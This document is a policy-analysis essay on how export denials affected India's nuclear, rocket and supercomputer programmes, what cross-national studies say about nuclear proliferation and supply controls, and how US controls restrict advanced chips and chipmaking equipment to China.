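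The main difficulty in the early years was finding enough heavy water. Each Madras reactor needed about 250 tonnes to start. India's heavy-water plants had a nominal capacity of more than 300 tonnes a year, but design flaws and breakdowns kept output below 50 until the 1984–85 financial year, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986). At that rate, filling one reactor would have taken more than five years' output. The Soviet Union agreed to supply 456 tonnes between 1976 and 1985, but only under safeguards, and India wanted to keep Madras free of inspection.

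India started both Madras reactors anyway, along with a new research reactor, Dhruva. Foreign Policy calculated from production, imports and leaks that in 1985 India was about 293 tonnes short of the uninspected heavy water it needed to run them, with a largest credible error of about 60 tonnes. It concluded that India had either diverted inspected heavy water or secretly imported some, probably from China. India denied doing either, and China denied the secret import. If the calculation is right, the reactors India regards as its first independent ones started up on foreign heavy water.

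Until the mid-1990s India's reactors also had some of the world's lowest capacity factors, the share of their maximum possible output that they produce. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes this to the technical difficulties of isolation. The average then rose from 60% in 1995 to 85% in 2001–02, when the NSG's rules were at their strictest, so Indian engineers must have solved many of the problems themselves. They had also learned to build quickly. Tarapur 4, the first 540-megawatt reactor, began its chain reaction in 2005, five years after workers poured the first concrete and seven months ahead of schedule.

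India took about a decade after Canada left to start the first Madras reactor, and about two more decades to learn to build and run such reactors well. It would have needed some of that time even with Canadian teachers. Canada's own work in India also had problems, since India had to reduce the first Rajasthan reactor's rated power early in its life and has hardly run it since 2002.

### Targets and results

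India's Department of Atomic Energy has promised far more electricity than it has delivered. The figures below come from Tellis, the World Nuclear Association and Prayas, an Indian research group.

| Target set in | Capacity promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 8,000 megawatts by 1980 | Under 1,000 |
| 1984 | 10,000 by 2000 | 1,840 |
| About 2004 | 20,000 by 2020 | About 6,700 |
| 2009 | 60,000 by 2032 | Target since cut to about 22,500 |
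| 2018 | 13,480 by 2024 | 7,425 |

Technology denial was probably not the main cause of India's nuclear power shortfall. India was not close to its targets before 1974, and it did not catch up after 2008, when the NSG lifted its ban. Denial is nevertheless the usual defence for the shortfall. *India's Nuclear Power Journey*, from the New Delhi think tank CAPSS, argues that sanctions caused delays and cost overruns by forcing India to rely on domestic research and industry.

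Bhabha's target for India's nuclear power capacity in 1980 was out of reach before any supplier had refused India anything. In early 1974 India had three power reactors with a combined capacity of about 600 megawatts, and it would have had to add more than twelve times that much in six years to meet the target.

Progress after 2008 was slow too. Builders poured the first concrete for Kakrapar 3, the first 700-megawatt reactor, in November 2010 and expected it to start within five years, but it took almost ten. The state company building it blamed the delay on late deliveries from Indian manufacturers and a 2010 law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. The law also kept American and French companies from building the reactors India had hoped to import. *A Decade After the Nuclear Deal* (Gupta and Ramana, 2019) concludes that the promised increase in nuclear power never came.

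Imported reactors could also take a long time to build. Construction at Kudankulam began in 2002, fourteen years after the agreement with the Soviet Union. The first unit was due to enter service in 2008 but did so only at the end of 2014, partly because Indian engineers had to adapt to an unfamiliar design and partly because of local protests. Estimates of how much technology denial delayed India's nuclear programme should therefore allow for the possibility that foreign reactors would have been late too.

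Tellis lists several domestic causes of the shortfall. Land is expensive and residents often oppose new plants. Governments were reluctant to pay for reactors whose electricity cost more than power from other sources, so the state operator borrowed, and its interest payments often exceeded the cost of the components. The operator also ordered reactors one or two at a time, so its suppliers had no economies of scale.

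Denial still explains part of the poor record between 1974 and the mid-1990s, when India was struggling to make heavy water and keep its reactors running. The novelist Amitav Ghosh quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, the programme's best-known critic, citing a 1998 audit of the plan behind the 1984 target. According to the audit, India had spent about 53 billion rupees on the plan without adding any generation. The Frontline review *Nuclear questions* argues that Ramana ignores India's isolation after 1974. The objection is fair for this period, but isolation alone does not explain the missed targets, because India fell short by similar margins with and without foreign suppliers.

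### The uranium shortage and the 2008 waiver

In the 2000s India had enough working reactors but too little fuel. It had only modest uranium deposits and could not import uranium for the reactors it kept closed to inspectors. By mid-2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity, and the uranium shortage had delayed the start of a new one, Kaiga 4, by about 30 months.

In *Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008), India's Comptroller and Auditor General found that the country had enough uranium in the ground for 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors and blamed the fuel shortage largely on poor planning and mismanagement, according to Frontline's *Fuel crisis* (2009). The auditors put the lost output at 21,845 million kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees, according to PSEBEA's *Atomic energy could have lit 40 million homes*. That is a little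 under half of what India's nuclear plants generated in 2023. The atomic energy department accepted the auditors' facts but called the estimate of losses theoretical and misleading.

Even given the auditors' finding, the embargo was partly to blame for the lost electricity. The department created the uranium shortage by failing to open mines in time, partly because local people opposed them. But a country with access to the world market could have bought uranium until its mines caught up. Under the embargo India could not, so the planning mistake left generating capacity idle for years.

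The recovery after the ban ended supports this. In September 2008 the NSG's 45 members, under heavy American pressure, exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. Rajasthan 5 started up in November 2009 on Russian fuel. By 2017 India was running 14 reactors at their rated capacity on imported uranium and another eight at close to rated capacity on domestic uranium. Indian uranium mining remained a problem for some time, and the Deccan Herald reported that plants dependent on domestic fuel were running at 67% of capacity even after the mines had increased production.

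Goswami says that the United States "basically admitted defeat" by reaching its 2008 nuclear agreement with India. Denial had failed to make India give up its weapons, but thirty-four years of pressure did win a limited concession. India was short of fuel and wanted the agreement badly, so it agreed to open eight more reactors to inspection, in addition to the six already covered by older or Russian contracts.

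Squassoni thought it much too limited. The NSG did not publicly agree to cut off exports if India tested again, nor to withhold technologies useful for making weapons. She also pointed out that the United States, France and Russia all expected to profit from Indian orders, so their decision to end the ban is weak evidence of whether it was still slowing India down.

### Electricity and weapons

Denial hurt India's electricity supply much more than its ability to make a bomb. India had separated the plutonium for its test before any foreign supplier cut it off, and it kept both the CIRUS reactor and the separation plant. Foreign Policy estimated in 1986 that India had enough plutonium for five to ten bombs. India had promised foreign suppliers that it would use all of this plutonium peacefully.

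Reactors that India built itself carried no such promises. The magazine calculated that the two Madras reactors and Dhruva might together produce enough unrestricted plutonium for 15 bombs a year. When Canada stopped helping India, it also gave up the chance to require inspections of the next reactors. This may not have made much difference, because Indian leaders valued their freedom of action and might have built some uninspected reactors anyway. The shortage of heavy water probably delayed the reactors India built itself, and the extra plutonium they produced, somewhat.

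After its 1974 test, India did not test again until 1998. Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) describes test preparations that prime ministers halted in the early 1980s and in 1995, so the 24-year gap reflects political decisions more than missing technology.

The end of the embargo may have helped India's weapons programme more than the embargo had hurt it. A uranium shortage had forced India to divide its supply between electricity and weapons. The 2008 waiver eased that shortage by letting India import uranium for its inspected reactors, so it could reserve more of its domestic uranium for military use.

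### The cryogenic engine

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, so a launcher with one in its upper stage can carry heavier communications satellites. It is hard to build because its pumps must handle hydrogen at about −253°C beside a combustion chamber at thousands of degrees.

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had no such engine in 1991, but it had put a small satellite into orbit on its own rocket in 1980. Goswami dates the denial of space technology to the 1970s, whereas Sood describes extensive cooperation in that decade with the United States, the Soviet Union and France. In Sood's account, the restrictions began with the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, in which seven governments agreed to limit exports of rockets able to carry a nuclear warhead. Their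 rules treated satellite launchers the same as missiles.

In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet space company Glavkosmos for cryogenic engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected that the deal breached the Missile Technology Control Regime, although neither the Soviet Union nor India had joined it. In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos (Sood dates the sanctions to 1993). Russia gave way in 1993 and revised the contract, agreeing to sell India seven finished engines without the technology to make them.

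India could buy the finished Russian engine but not the equipment to make it. ISRO could therefore plan its new launcher around that engine, and the rocket first flew in 2001. ISRO had begun developing its own engine in 1994. The first flight with the Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014.

India took twenty years, from 1994 to 2014, to develop and fly its own engine, but the refusal delayed that first flight by at most 13 years, unless the dispute also held up the rest of the rocket. The launcher did not fly until 2001, so an Indian engine finished earlier would have had to wait. The delay was probably shorter than 13 years, since Indian factories would have needed time to master the Russian design even with full instruction. Satellite launches were delayed even less, because the Russian engines were available and India could pay Europe's Arianespace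 to launch its heaviest satellites.

The refusal of rocket engines probably did little to slow India's missile programme. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that burned it could not stay ready for launch. India had already tested its Agni missile, which used other fuels, in 1989. Sood calls the engines "patently intended" for civilian satellite launchers, and the history of the missile and launcher programmes supports him.

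### A supercomputer with British processors

In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India one of the larger supercomputers made by Cray, then the leading manufacturer, because India might have used it for weapons research. It did sell India a smaller Cray for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build an alternative, and in 1991 the centre completed a supercomputer called the PARAM 8000.

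A Cray got its speed from a few very fast processors of the company's own design. India had no factory that could make anything similar, so C-DAC linked dozens of cheaper processors, each with its own memory, and divided every calculation among them. It imported transputers, processors that the British company Inmos sold commercially and had designed to be linked this way. Later PARAM machines used American processors from Intel and Sun.

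C-DAC designed the overall machine and wrote the software that let programmers split a problem across its processors. The work was difficult, and it gave India engineers who could build more such computers. But the PARAM 8000, which took the place of an imported computer, still depended on imported chips, much as Huawei's Ascend 910C later relied on foreign silicon. If Britain had refused to sell transputers, C-DAC would have had to find another supplier or stop.

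The PARAM could not do everything a Cray could. Scientists had to rewrite their programs for it, and calculations whose parts constantly exchanged data sped up less when split among its processors. The refusal delayed India by perhaps three or four years in work that suited the PARAM, and in 1991 India still had no equivalent to the Cray for other work.

Goswami instead begins with the American sanctions that followed India's 1998 nuclear tests. He thinks India had few supercomputing strengths of its own at the time, though C-DAC had been building machines for a decade. As evidence of success, he cites a national programme launched in 2015, under which India has installed 37 supercomputers with about half their content made at home. One machine, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world, but it runs on Nvidia processors. Goswami concedes that India has a long way to go.

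American controls on selling high-performance computers to India also continued long after its early success with the PARAM 8000. *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2023) notes that members of Congress introduced a bill in September 2023 to make these sales easier. India still had reasons to want American computers 32 years after the PARAM 8000.

### Whether denial made India stronger

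Goswami argues that a country denied technology can come out stronger than before if it has both research capability and access to other partners. His example is India's space programme. In nuclear power, he thinks, India had the research capability but few partners.

If suppliers had kept selling, India would probably have built much the same nuclear reactors. In 1964 it had picked a design suited to its own factories, and Bhabha's plan already called for Indian versions of the Canadian reactors. So when Canada left, India lost technical guidance but already had a motive to build its own reactors. Denial may have made Indian governments more willing to pay for heavy-water plants and fuel factories, which the programme would have included anyway.

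The rocket engine supports Goswami's argument even less. In 1991 ISRO had a contract to learn how to make the engine, so it was not choosing to remain a customer, and the refusal stopped it from learning the quick way. Goswami points to India's success in selling cheap satellite launches, but most of those sales involved a smaller rocket with no cryogenic engine. India later put a larger engine of its own design on a heavier launcher, which carried commercial satellites for OneWeb in 2022 and 2023. Taking longer to learn may have helped India's engineers design that engine, but Russian instruction in the 1990s could have helped them too.

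Goswami's argument is strongest for computers. Without the refusal, India would very likely have bought the Cray and might not have founded C-DAC. At modest cost, the refusal created demand and an institution that free trade probably would not have. This was possible because India could still buy the most difficult components in Britain.

Denial also changed the institutions it affected. Sood describes a group in the nuclear establishment that came to treat self-reliance as an article of faith and any suggestion of using foreign technology as heresy. Tellis accepts that sanctions caused real delays, but notes that officials who blame sanctions for missed targets undermine their boast that the programme was always self-reliant.

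The department rarely had to choose between those claims, because its weapons work protected it. In the 1990s critics attacked it for failing to produce the electricity it had promised. In *History of The Power of Promise*, Ramana calls the tests of May 1998 a "godsend" for the department. Indian taxpayers and electricity users paid for the delays, and the embargo made it harder for them to tell how much of the cost was due to the department's own mistakes.

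## What studies across many nuclear programmes found

India and Pakistan both kept working on nuclear technology for decades despite foreign pressure, so their histories reveal little about states that gave up or never began. Researchers have compared programmes in many countries to find wider patterns. They disagree about how hard the technology still is, whether foreign help speeds a programme up, and whether pressure works mainly on states that never start. None of them calculates a delay in years, but their findings help predict when a delay will be long or short.

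### How hard a centrifuge is to build

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, bases this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. Seventeen of them began with small, simple machines, and 14 of those 17 improved them enough for weapons production without help. Kemp gives many of the details in a chapter of Sokolski's collection *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

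The simple centrifuge came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped perfect it by 1953. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it in the United States under a government contract, and the US government published his reports. It soon tried to classify the technology, but by then the reports had spread around the world. Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil started programmes over the next two decades, and almost all worked from Zippe's reports.

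The teams were small. The American and British programmes of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff, who had no relevant experience and used the kind of metalworking tools found in a college machine shop. They produced a design ready for mass production in about 15 months, with less than 20 person-years of work. Australia's programme took almost six years, the slowest unaided programme on record, but it never had more than six people. The average for programmes with known dates was 25 months, give or take 11.

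Making the machines in quantity is a bigger job but easier. Kemp estimates that about 5,000 of them could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A workshop of 15 to 30 people could build that many in a year by finishing 20 a day. At the price a German firm asked for a similar machine in 1959, all 5,000 would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, not counting the building, pipes and control systems.

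Export controls cover few centrifuge parts. Suppliers restrict finished rotor tubes, but a state can make its own from uncontrolled metal. They also restrict the kind of high-frequency inverters that Britain tried to keep from Pakistan, but British engineers had powered their own first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

Pakistan was vulnerable to the loss of imported parts because it had chosen a centrifuge that was much harder to build. Khan's stolen drawings were for an advanced model and lacked key manufacturing specifications. Kemp thinks the drawings probably slowed Pakistan down compared with working on its own, and he estimates that its design took six years to complete. The two-year delay that Williamson claimed for the American campaign therefore depended partly on Khan's choice, because the simple centrifuge would have required fewer foreign orders that could be blocked.

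### Why Kemp turns to motives

Kemp's argument for shifting policy towards motives depends on how hard centrifuges are to find. Governments can stop the sale of ordinary goods to a weapons programme only if they know the programme exists. A centrifuge plant is small and uses little power. The United States learned about the Soviet plants 34 years after the first one opened, when Russia told it. Libya's programme escaped detection for about 16 years. Even a known plant can pass as a source of civilian reactor fuel.

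If governments can neither keep centrifuges from a state nor count on finding them, they have to influence whether the state wants nuclear weapons. In *3 Questions*, an interview with MIT News, Kemp recommended easing the security threats that make states want these weapons and reducing the prestige of having them. He pointed out that most countries that developed centrifuges have not gone on to build weapons and seem satisfied with having the ability to do so.

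The sample of 20 countries includes only successes, so it shows how long a successful programme took but not how many others would have failed. Most of the early ones were also industrial countries, so the claim about developing countries is partly an extrapolation. A study by the American contractor Union Carbide Nuclear Company concluded that even unindustrialized Cuba could master centrifuges within eight years, but only with help from a larger nation. To build a bomb, a state with a working centrifuge still has to run a plant, make the uranium metal and design a weapon.

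Kemp considers export controls useful against high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins writes that Kemp also accepts that controls delay states by making them develop and troubleshoot the machines themselves. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, broadly agrees with Kemp. Kemp's evidence therefore strongly suggests that denial cannot prevent a bomb indefinitely, but it is compatible with a delay of a year or more.

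### Why later programmes took longer

Later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones, though they should have been faster if the technology had become easier. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), lists 17 nuclear weapons projects. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in 1970 or later, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

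| Country | Start | Outcome when Hymans wrote | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Uncertain | 26 |
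| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

The slowdown is real, but its size is uncertain because the 17-year average covers only three projects, which took very different lengths of time. South Africa's was faster than the average project before 1970, and leaving out North Korea's lowers the 17-year average to 11.5. The end dates are also debatable. Hymans counts 18 years for Pakistan, ending in 1990, but Perkovich thinks it had a rudimentary capability by 1987. Hymans counts 29 years for North Korea, ending in 2009, three years after its first test. With the earlier dates, the average is about 15 years, still roughly double the average before 1970.

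Hymans blames poor management for the failure of nuclear programmes. According to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment, he contrasts China with Yugoslavia. Mao gave the Chinese project high priority and left it to a gifted organizer, Nie Rongzhen, who could draw on his staff's professionalism and patriotism. Tito's programme was badly organized and lost scientists to the West. When he ordered his generals to match India's 1974 test, they failed.

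Bad management cannot explain every failure on the list, since outsiders ended several of the projects. American pressure stopped South Korea's project, the 1991 war stopped Iraq's, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Hymans could reply that a better-run Iraqi project might have finished before the war. But South Korea's project had run for only eight years and Syria's for six, about as long as the successful early projects took, so their failures are weak evidence of bad management.

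Supply controls could instead explain the slowdown, and the timing partly fits. Before 1970, the Soviet Union helped China and France helped Israel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect that year, and a reviewer in the ISSF roundtable on Hymans's book names it as a rival explanation. Exporters also became more cautious after India's test in 1974. But five of the ten later projects started by 1974, before suppliers had agreed on common rules, and nine started before those rules covered dual-use goods.

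The countries seeking the bomb had also changed. By 1970 the main industrial powers either had it or had decided to do without it, often under American protection. Most of those that tried later had weaker industries and, in many cases, weaker institutions. Denial probably hurt them more, because a badly run programme struggles to replace a part it can no longer buy. Kemp likewise thinks technology controls aggravated internal weaknesses in Libya and possibly Iraq. Seventeen projects are too few to separate the effects of management, industry and supply controls.

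### Whether foreign help speeds up a programme

Studies of nuclear assistance offer indirect evidence about denial. If help makes a state more likely to get the bomb, withholding help should make the state less likely to get it, or delay it.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tests this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He defines "sensitive" assistance as help designing or building a weapon, a large supply of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He estimates how such assistance changes a state's hazard, the chance that a state still without the bomb acquires it in a given year. His model controls for each country's wealth, industry, rivals, allies and political system.

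Sensitive help raised the hazard by 711%, making it about eight times as high. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, it raised the hazard by 338%, making it a little over four times as high. The second figure is more useful here because it leaves out countries that were not trying to build weapons. In both comparisons, a substantial industrial base mattered more than foreign help.

These estimates rest on very few events. Of the nine countries that acquired the bomb in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Kroenig's standard errors imply that the eightfold increase could plausibly be from about 2 to 28 times, and the fourfold increase from barely above 1 to about 17 times. The results still held when he removed each of the three countries in turn.

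Nine of the 12 countries that Kroenig lists as recipients had not acquired the bomb by 2000. He also treats very different kinds of help alike. Pakistan counts as a recipient from 1974 because of the reprocessing plant that France never finished. Egypt is on the list for French help in 1980, yet elsewhere Kroenig cites it as an example of a state that failed because no supplier would help it.

Suppliers are also selective about whom they help. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, argues that states give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies and to court the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may thus be more likely both to receive help and to want the bomb. Kroenig tries to correct for this by matching each recipient with a similar country that got no help, and the estimated effect grows to more than 1,200%. But he can match countries only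 on what he can measure, which does not include how badly a government wanted the bomb.

Fuhrmann found a similar effect for ordinary civilian cooperation, which Kroenig's definition excludes. In *Spreading Temptation* he analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. India's CIRUS reactor fits his argument well.

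Other scholars think this overlooks the influence a supplier gains. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link between civilian programmes and weapons, and *Supply to Deny* argues that nuclear supply has strengthened efforts to stop the spread of weapons. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the threat of losing American nuclear exports helped steer South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Sweden away from the bomb. A government can make that threat only if it is selling something, so refusing civilian trade from the start gives up some influence later.

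Alexander Montgomery argues that even sensitive help can slow a programme down. He made this case in a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me", and restates it in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Drawings and parts arrive without tacit knowledge, the skills that engineers learn by practice and cannot easily write down. The recipient may also lack the factories or trained staff that the original designers took for granted. The governments most eager to save time with foreign help are often the least able to use it.

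His main case is the network through which Khan sold centrifuge technology to other states. The European owners of Khan's original design had already abandoned it. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and had to change its plans for the whole enrichment plant when it switched to Khan's. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Iran recognized that the design was poor but did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Because every customer used the same parts, intelligence agencies that knew what Pakistan was buying could also recognize the other customers' orders. In 2003 they tracked a shipment for Libya from the factory and intercepted it.

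Montgomery's argument has the same problem as Kroenig's, in reverse. Badly run states seek help, so the help may not have caused their slow progress. To show that Khan delayed Libya, Montgomery would need good reason to think Libya could have built a simple centrifuge by itself, but Kemp's two-year average comes mostly from much more capable countries. North Korea did better than Libya with Khan's technology. It chose one of his better designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first bomb used plutonium.

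The two sides are partly describing different kinds of help. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. The Soviet Union supplied China with key components and trained its technicians. Khan sold incomplete drawings and used parts. Kemp finds that only South Africa and Iraq received foreign centrifuge help sound and timely enough to speed up their programmes, both times from experienced German engineers. Suppliers therefore seem to gain most by withholding the help of people who have already built the machine.

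### States that never start

All these studies look mainly at countries that did something visible, such as starting a project or importing a plant. According to research summarized in Petrovics (2021), military force, threats and economic sanctions are expensive and fail more often than not against existing programmes, but they may still deter other governments that are considering one.

Miller's 2014 article on sanctions explains why both could be true. In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that threatened to cut off aid and nuclear trade to states pursuing sensitive technology. A government that depended on American support could see what it would lose by pursuing nuclear weapons and decide not to. The governments that went ahead were mostly those that had little to lose from a break with the United States or doubted it would carry out the threat. The United States therefore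 imposed sanctions mainly on the states least likely to yield.

Hymans's list allows a rough check of Miller's argument. South Korea and Pakistan, which both relied on American support, started their projects in the early 1970s, before the new laws. The four projects that started after 1978 were in North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which depended on the United States for protection. Miller's argument predicts this pattern, but there are very few cases, and the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same years could also have produced it.

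It is also hard to know why a government did not pursue nuclear weapons. Sweden and Italy dropped their interest in them, and pressure from suppliers was at most one of the reasons. In an earlier paper for a US Air Force research institute, Kincade thought that domestic political decisions explained the slowing spread of the bomb at least as well as supplier controls did. Miller's argument gives good reason to distrust a count of failed sanctions, but it does not establish how many programmes the threat of sanctions prevented.

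Deterrence of this kind may also help explain the slow projects in Hymans's table. If American threats discouraged well-connected states with strong industries, the remaining projects would have been in poorer, more isolated countries, which needed longer. Pressure would then have lowered the later success rate without delaying any particular programme.

### The suppliers' missing years

The Indian and Pakistani cases are a poor test of modern export controls because the Nuclear Suppliers Group barely functioned when Pakistan was building its enrichment plant. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British archives to explain why.

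The group's members quickly agreed on a list of specifically nuclear goods and on conditions for selling them. They could not agree to require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, because France had refused from the start. The Carter administration, which cared most about reprocessing, then moved the debate to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, told Stewart that this kicked the question "into the long grass". The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991.

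Members had discussed dual-use goods in the 1970s but agreed on no controls. According to Stewart, Britain had information as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. There were no meetings where Britain could raise the matter, so in 1978 it approached other governments one by one. In 1981 it proposed controls on centrifuge components in a separate body, the Zangger Committee, but the results were limited because the committee could deal only with specially designed nuclear items.

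The discovery of Iraq's secret programme brought the suppliers back together in 1991, and France was by then ready to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 the group adopted the inspection rule and a list of controlled dual-use goods. Members also began to tell one another when they refused an export licence, which made it harder for the buyer to get the same goods from another country.

Pakistan had the bomb by then, so its delay is evidence about improvised cooperation, in which some governments helped and others took a year to reply. The mature rules would probably have delayed Pakistan longer if it had been buying the same parts. But a state that faced such rules from the beginning might have built the simple centrifuge instead of Khan's design, which would have been harder to obstruct and to find.

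India is a slightly better test, since it was subject to the 1992 rules until 2008. It ran short of uranium in those years, but it already had a reactor industry and bomb material from earlier decades. Dalton (2026) considers American efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons "remarkably effective", but treats Israel, India and Pakistan as exceptions because their nuclear ambitions mostly came before the international rules.

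The mature group has also had gaps. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) describes how Russia sent fuel to Tarapur in 2001 under a safety exception, although almost all the other members thought this broke the rules. China later sold reactors to Pakistan and said that an older agreement allowed it. States seeking weapons could also go to suppliers outside the group. Syria got a reactor from North Korea, and Libya, Iran and North Korea went to Khan. If Montgomery is right about the poor quality of Khan's goods, pushing buyers towards him was a useful effect of the controls.

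### What the studies support together

Denial seems to delay a programme most when the state depends on imported parts or foreign experts and has trouble organizing its own engineers. It should delay a competent team much less if the team settles for a simple centrifuge. The basic design of such a centrifuge has hardly needed to change since 1960, unlike that of a leading chip. Kemp, Hymans and Montgomery disagree about much else, but all think a state's ability to run a technical project matters a great deal.

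Miller also argues that the threat of losing trade and aid can affect more countries than the refusal to supply technology. The threat depends on the target having something to lose, and it had little effect on governments that already expected hostility from the United States.

These findings do not provide a standard number of years by which an embargo delays a programme. Pakistan spent six years on its centrifuge design partly because Khan chose a poor machine, partly because his drawings had gaps, and partly because foreign governments blocked orders. An average across 20 countries cannot show how much of that time was due to the blocked orders.

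## What the chip controls withhold from China

Britain had to persuade other supplier governments one at a time when it tried to keep inverters from Pakistan in 1978, but the United States can forbid many foreign companies to sell chips to China without persuading their governments. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, and under the "foreign direct product rule" the US government claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with them. A company that wants to ship a controlled item to China must apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. For the most advanced items, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses.

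| Item | Who controls the supply | Start of the main controls | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry services | TSMC and Samsung | May 2020 for Huawei, January 2025 for most other Chinese designers of advanced chips | Foundries must assume that an advanced chip is for AI unless they can show otherwise |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers | 2019 for EUV, October 2022 for many others | China can still buy older types |
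| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and AMD | October 2022 | BIS considers the Nvidia H200 case by case and normally refuses anything stronger |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | December 2024 | China can get it only inside a permitted chip |
| Remote computing | Owners of data centres outside China | November 2026 | Large Chinese users need a licensed supplier |

### Foundry services

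In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. It was targeting one company, citing national security and accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan, because the listing did not cover most foreign-made goods.

A year later the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said Huawei was undermining the earlier restrictions through an "indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips they had already started, so TSMC kept shipping until mid-September 2020. In August the administration extended the rule again to chips that other companies had designed, since Huawei could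 otherwise have bought those instead.

BIS listed two more Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries in October 2023. Foundries then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

These listings work only if the foundry knows who its customer is. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make two million dies for its Ascend processors, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. In January 2025, after the deception was discovered, BIS reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip at about 16 nanometres or below is an AI chip and therefore needs a licence for China. It can overcome the presumption if an approved company designed the chip, or if a trusted manufacturer confirms that the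 chip has too few transistors to count as an AI chip. A November 2026 rule leaves unapproved designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Chipmaking machines

The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but a chip factory needs many other machines, and the controls on those came later. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, so SMIC could keep buying most of what it wanted.

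The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send American machines to any Chinese factory, whoever owned it, that made logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, or the denser kinds of ordinary memory. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory. The official purpose was to limit China's ability to make chips for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy. CSIS describes a more ambitious strategy, in which the United States would also withhold Western components to keep China from building its own chipmaking machines.

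The American rule left a large gap because ASML could still sell China its best deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. DUV is the older way of printing circuits, but a factory can make quite fine patterns with it by exposing the same layer several times. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls, but Japan's only began on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September. ASML could also use some existing licences until the end of the year. ASML reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

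Neither government publicly named China as the target. The Dutch said they wanted to keep their goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve their technological leadership.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed export controls on two dozen more types of chipmaking machine in its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule also extended the bureau's authority over foreign-made machines, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The Dutch machine maker ASML still expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

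### Finished AI chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough.

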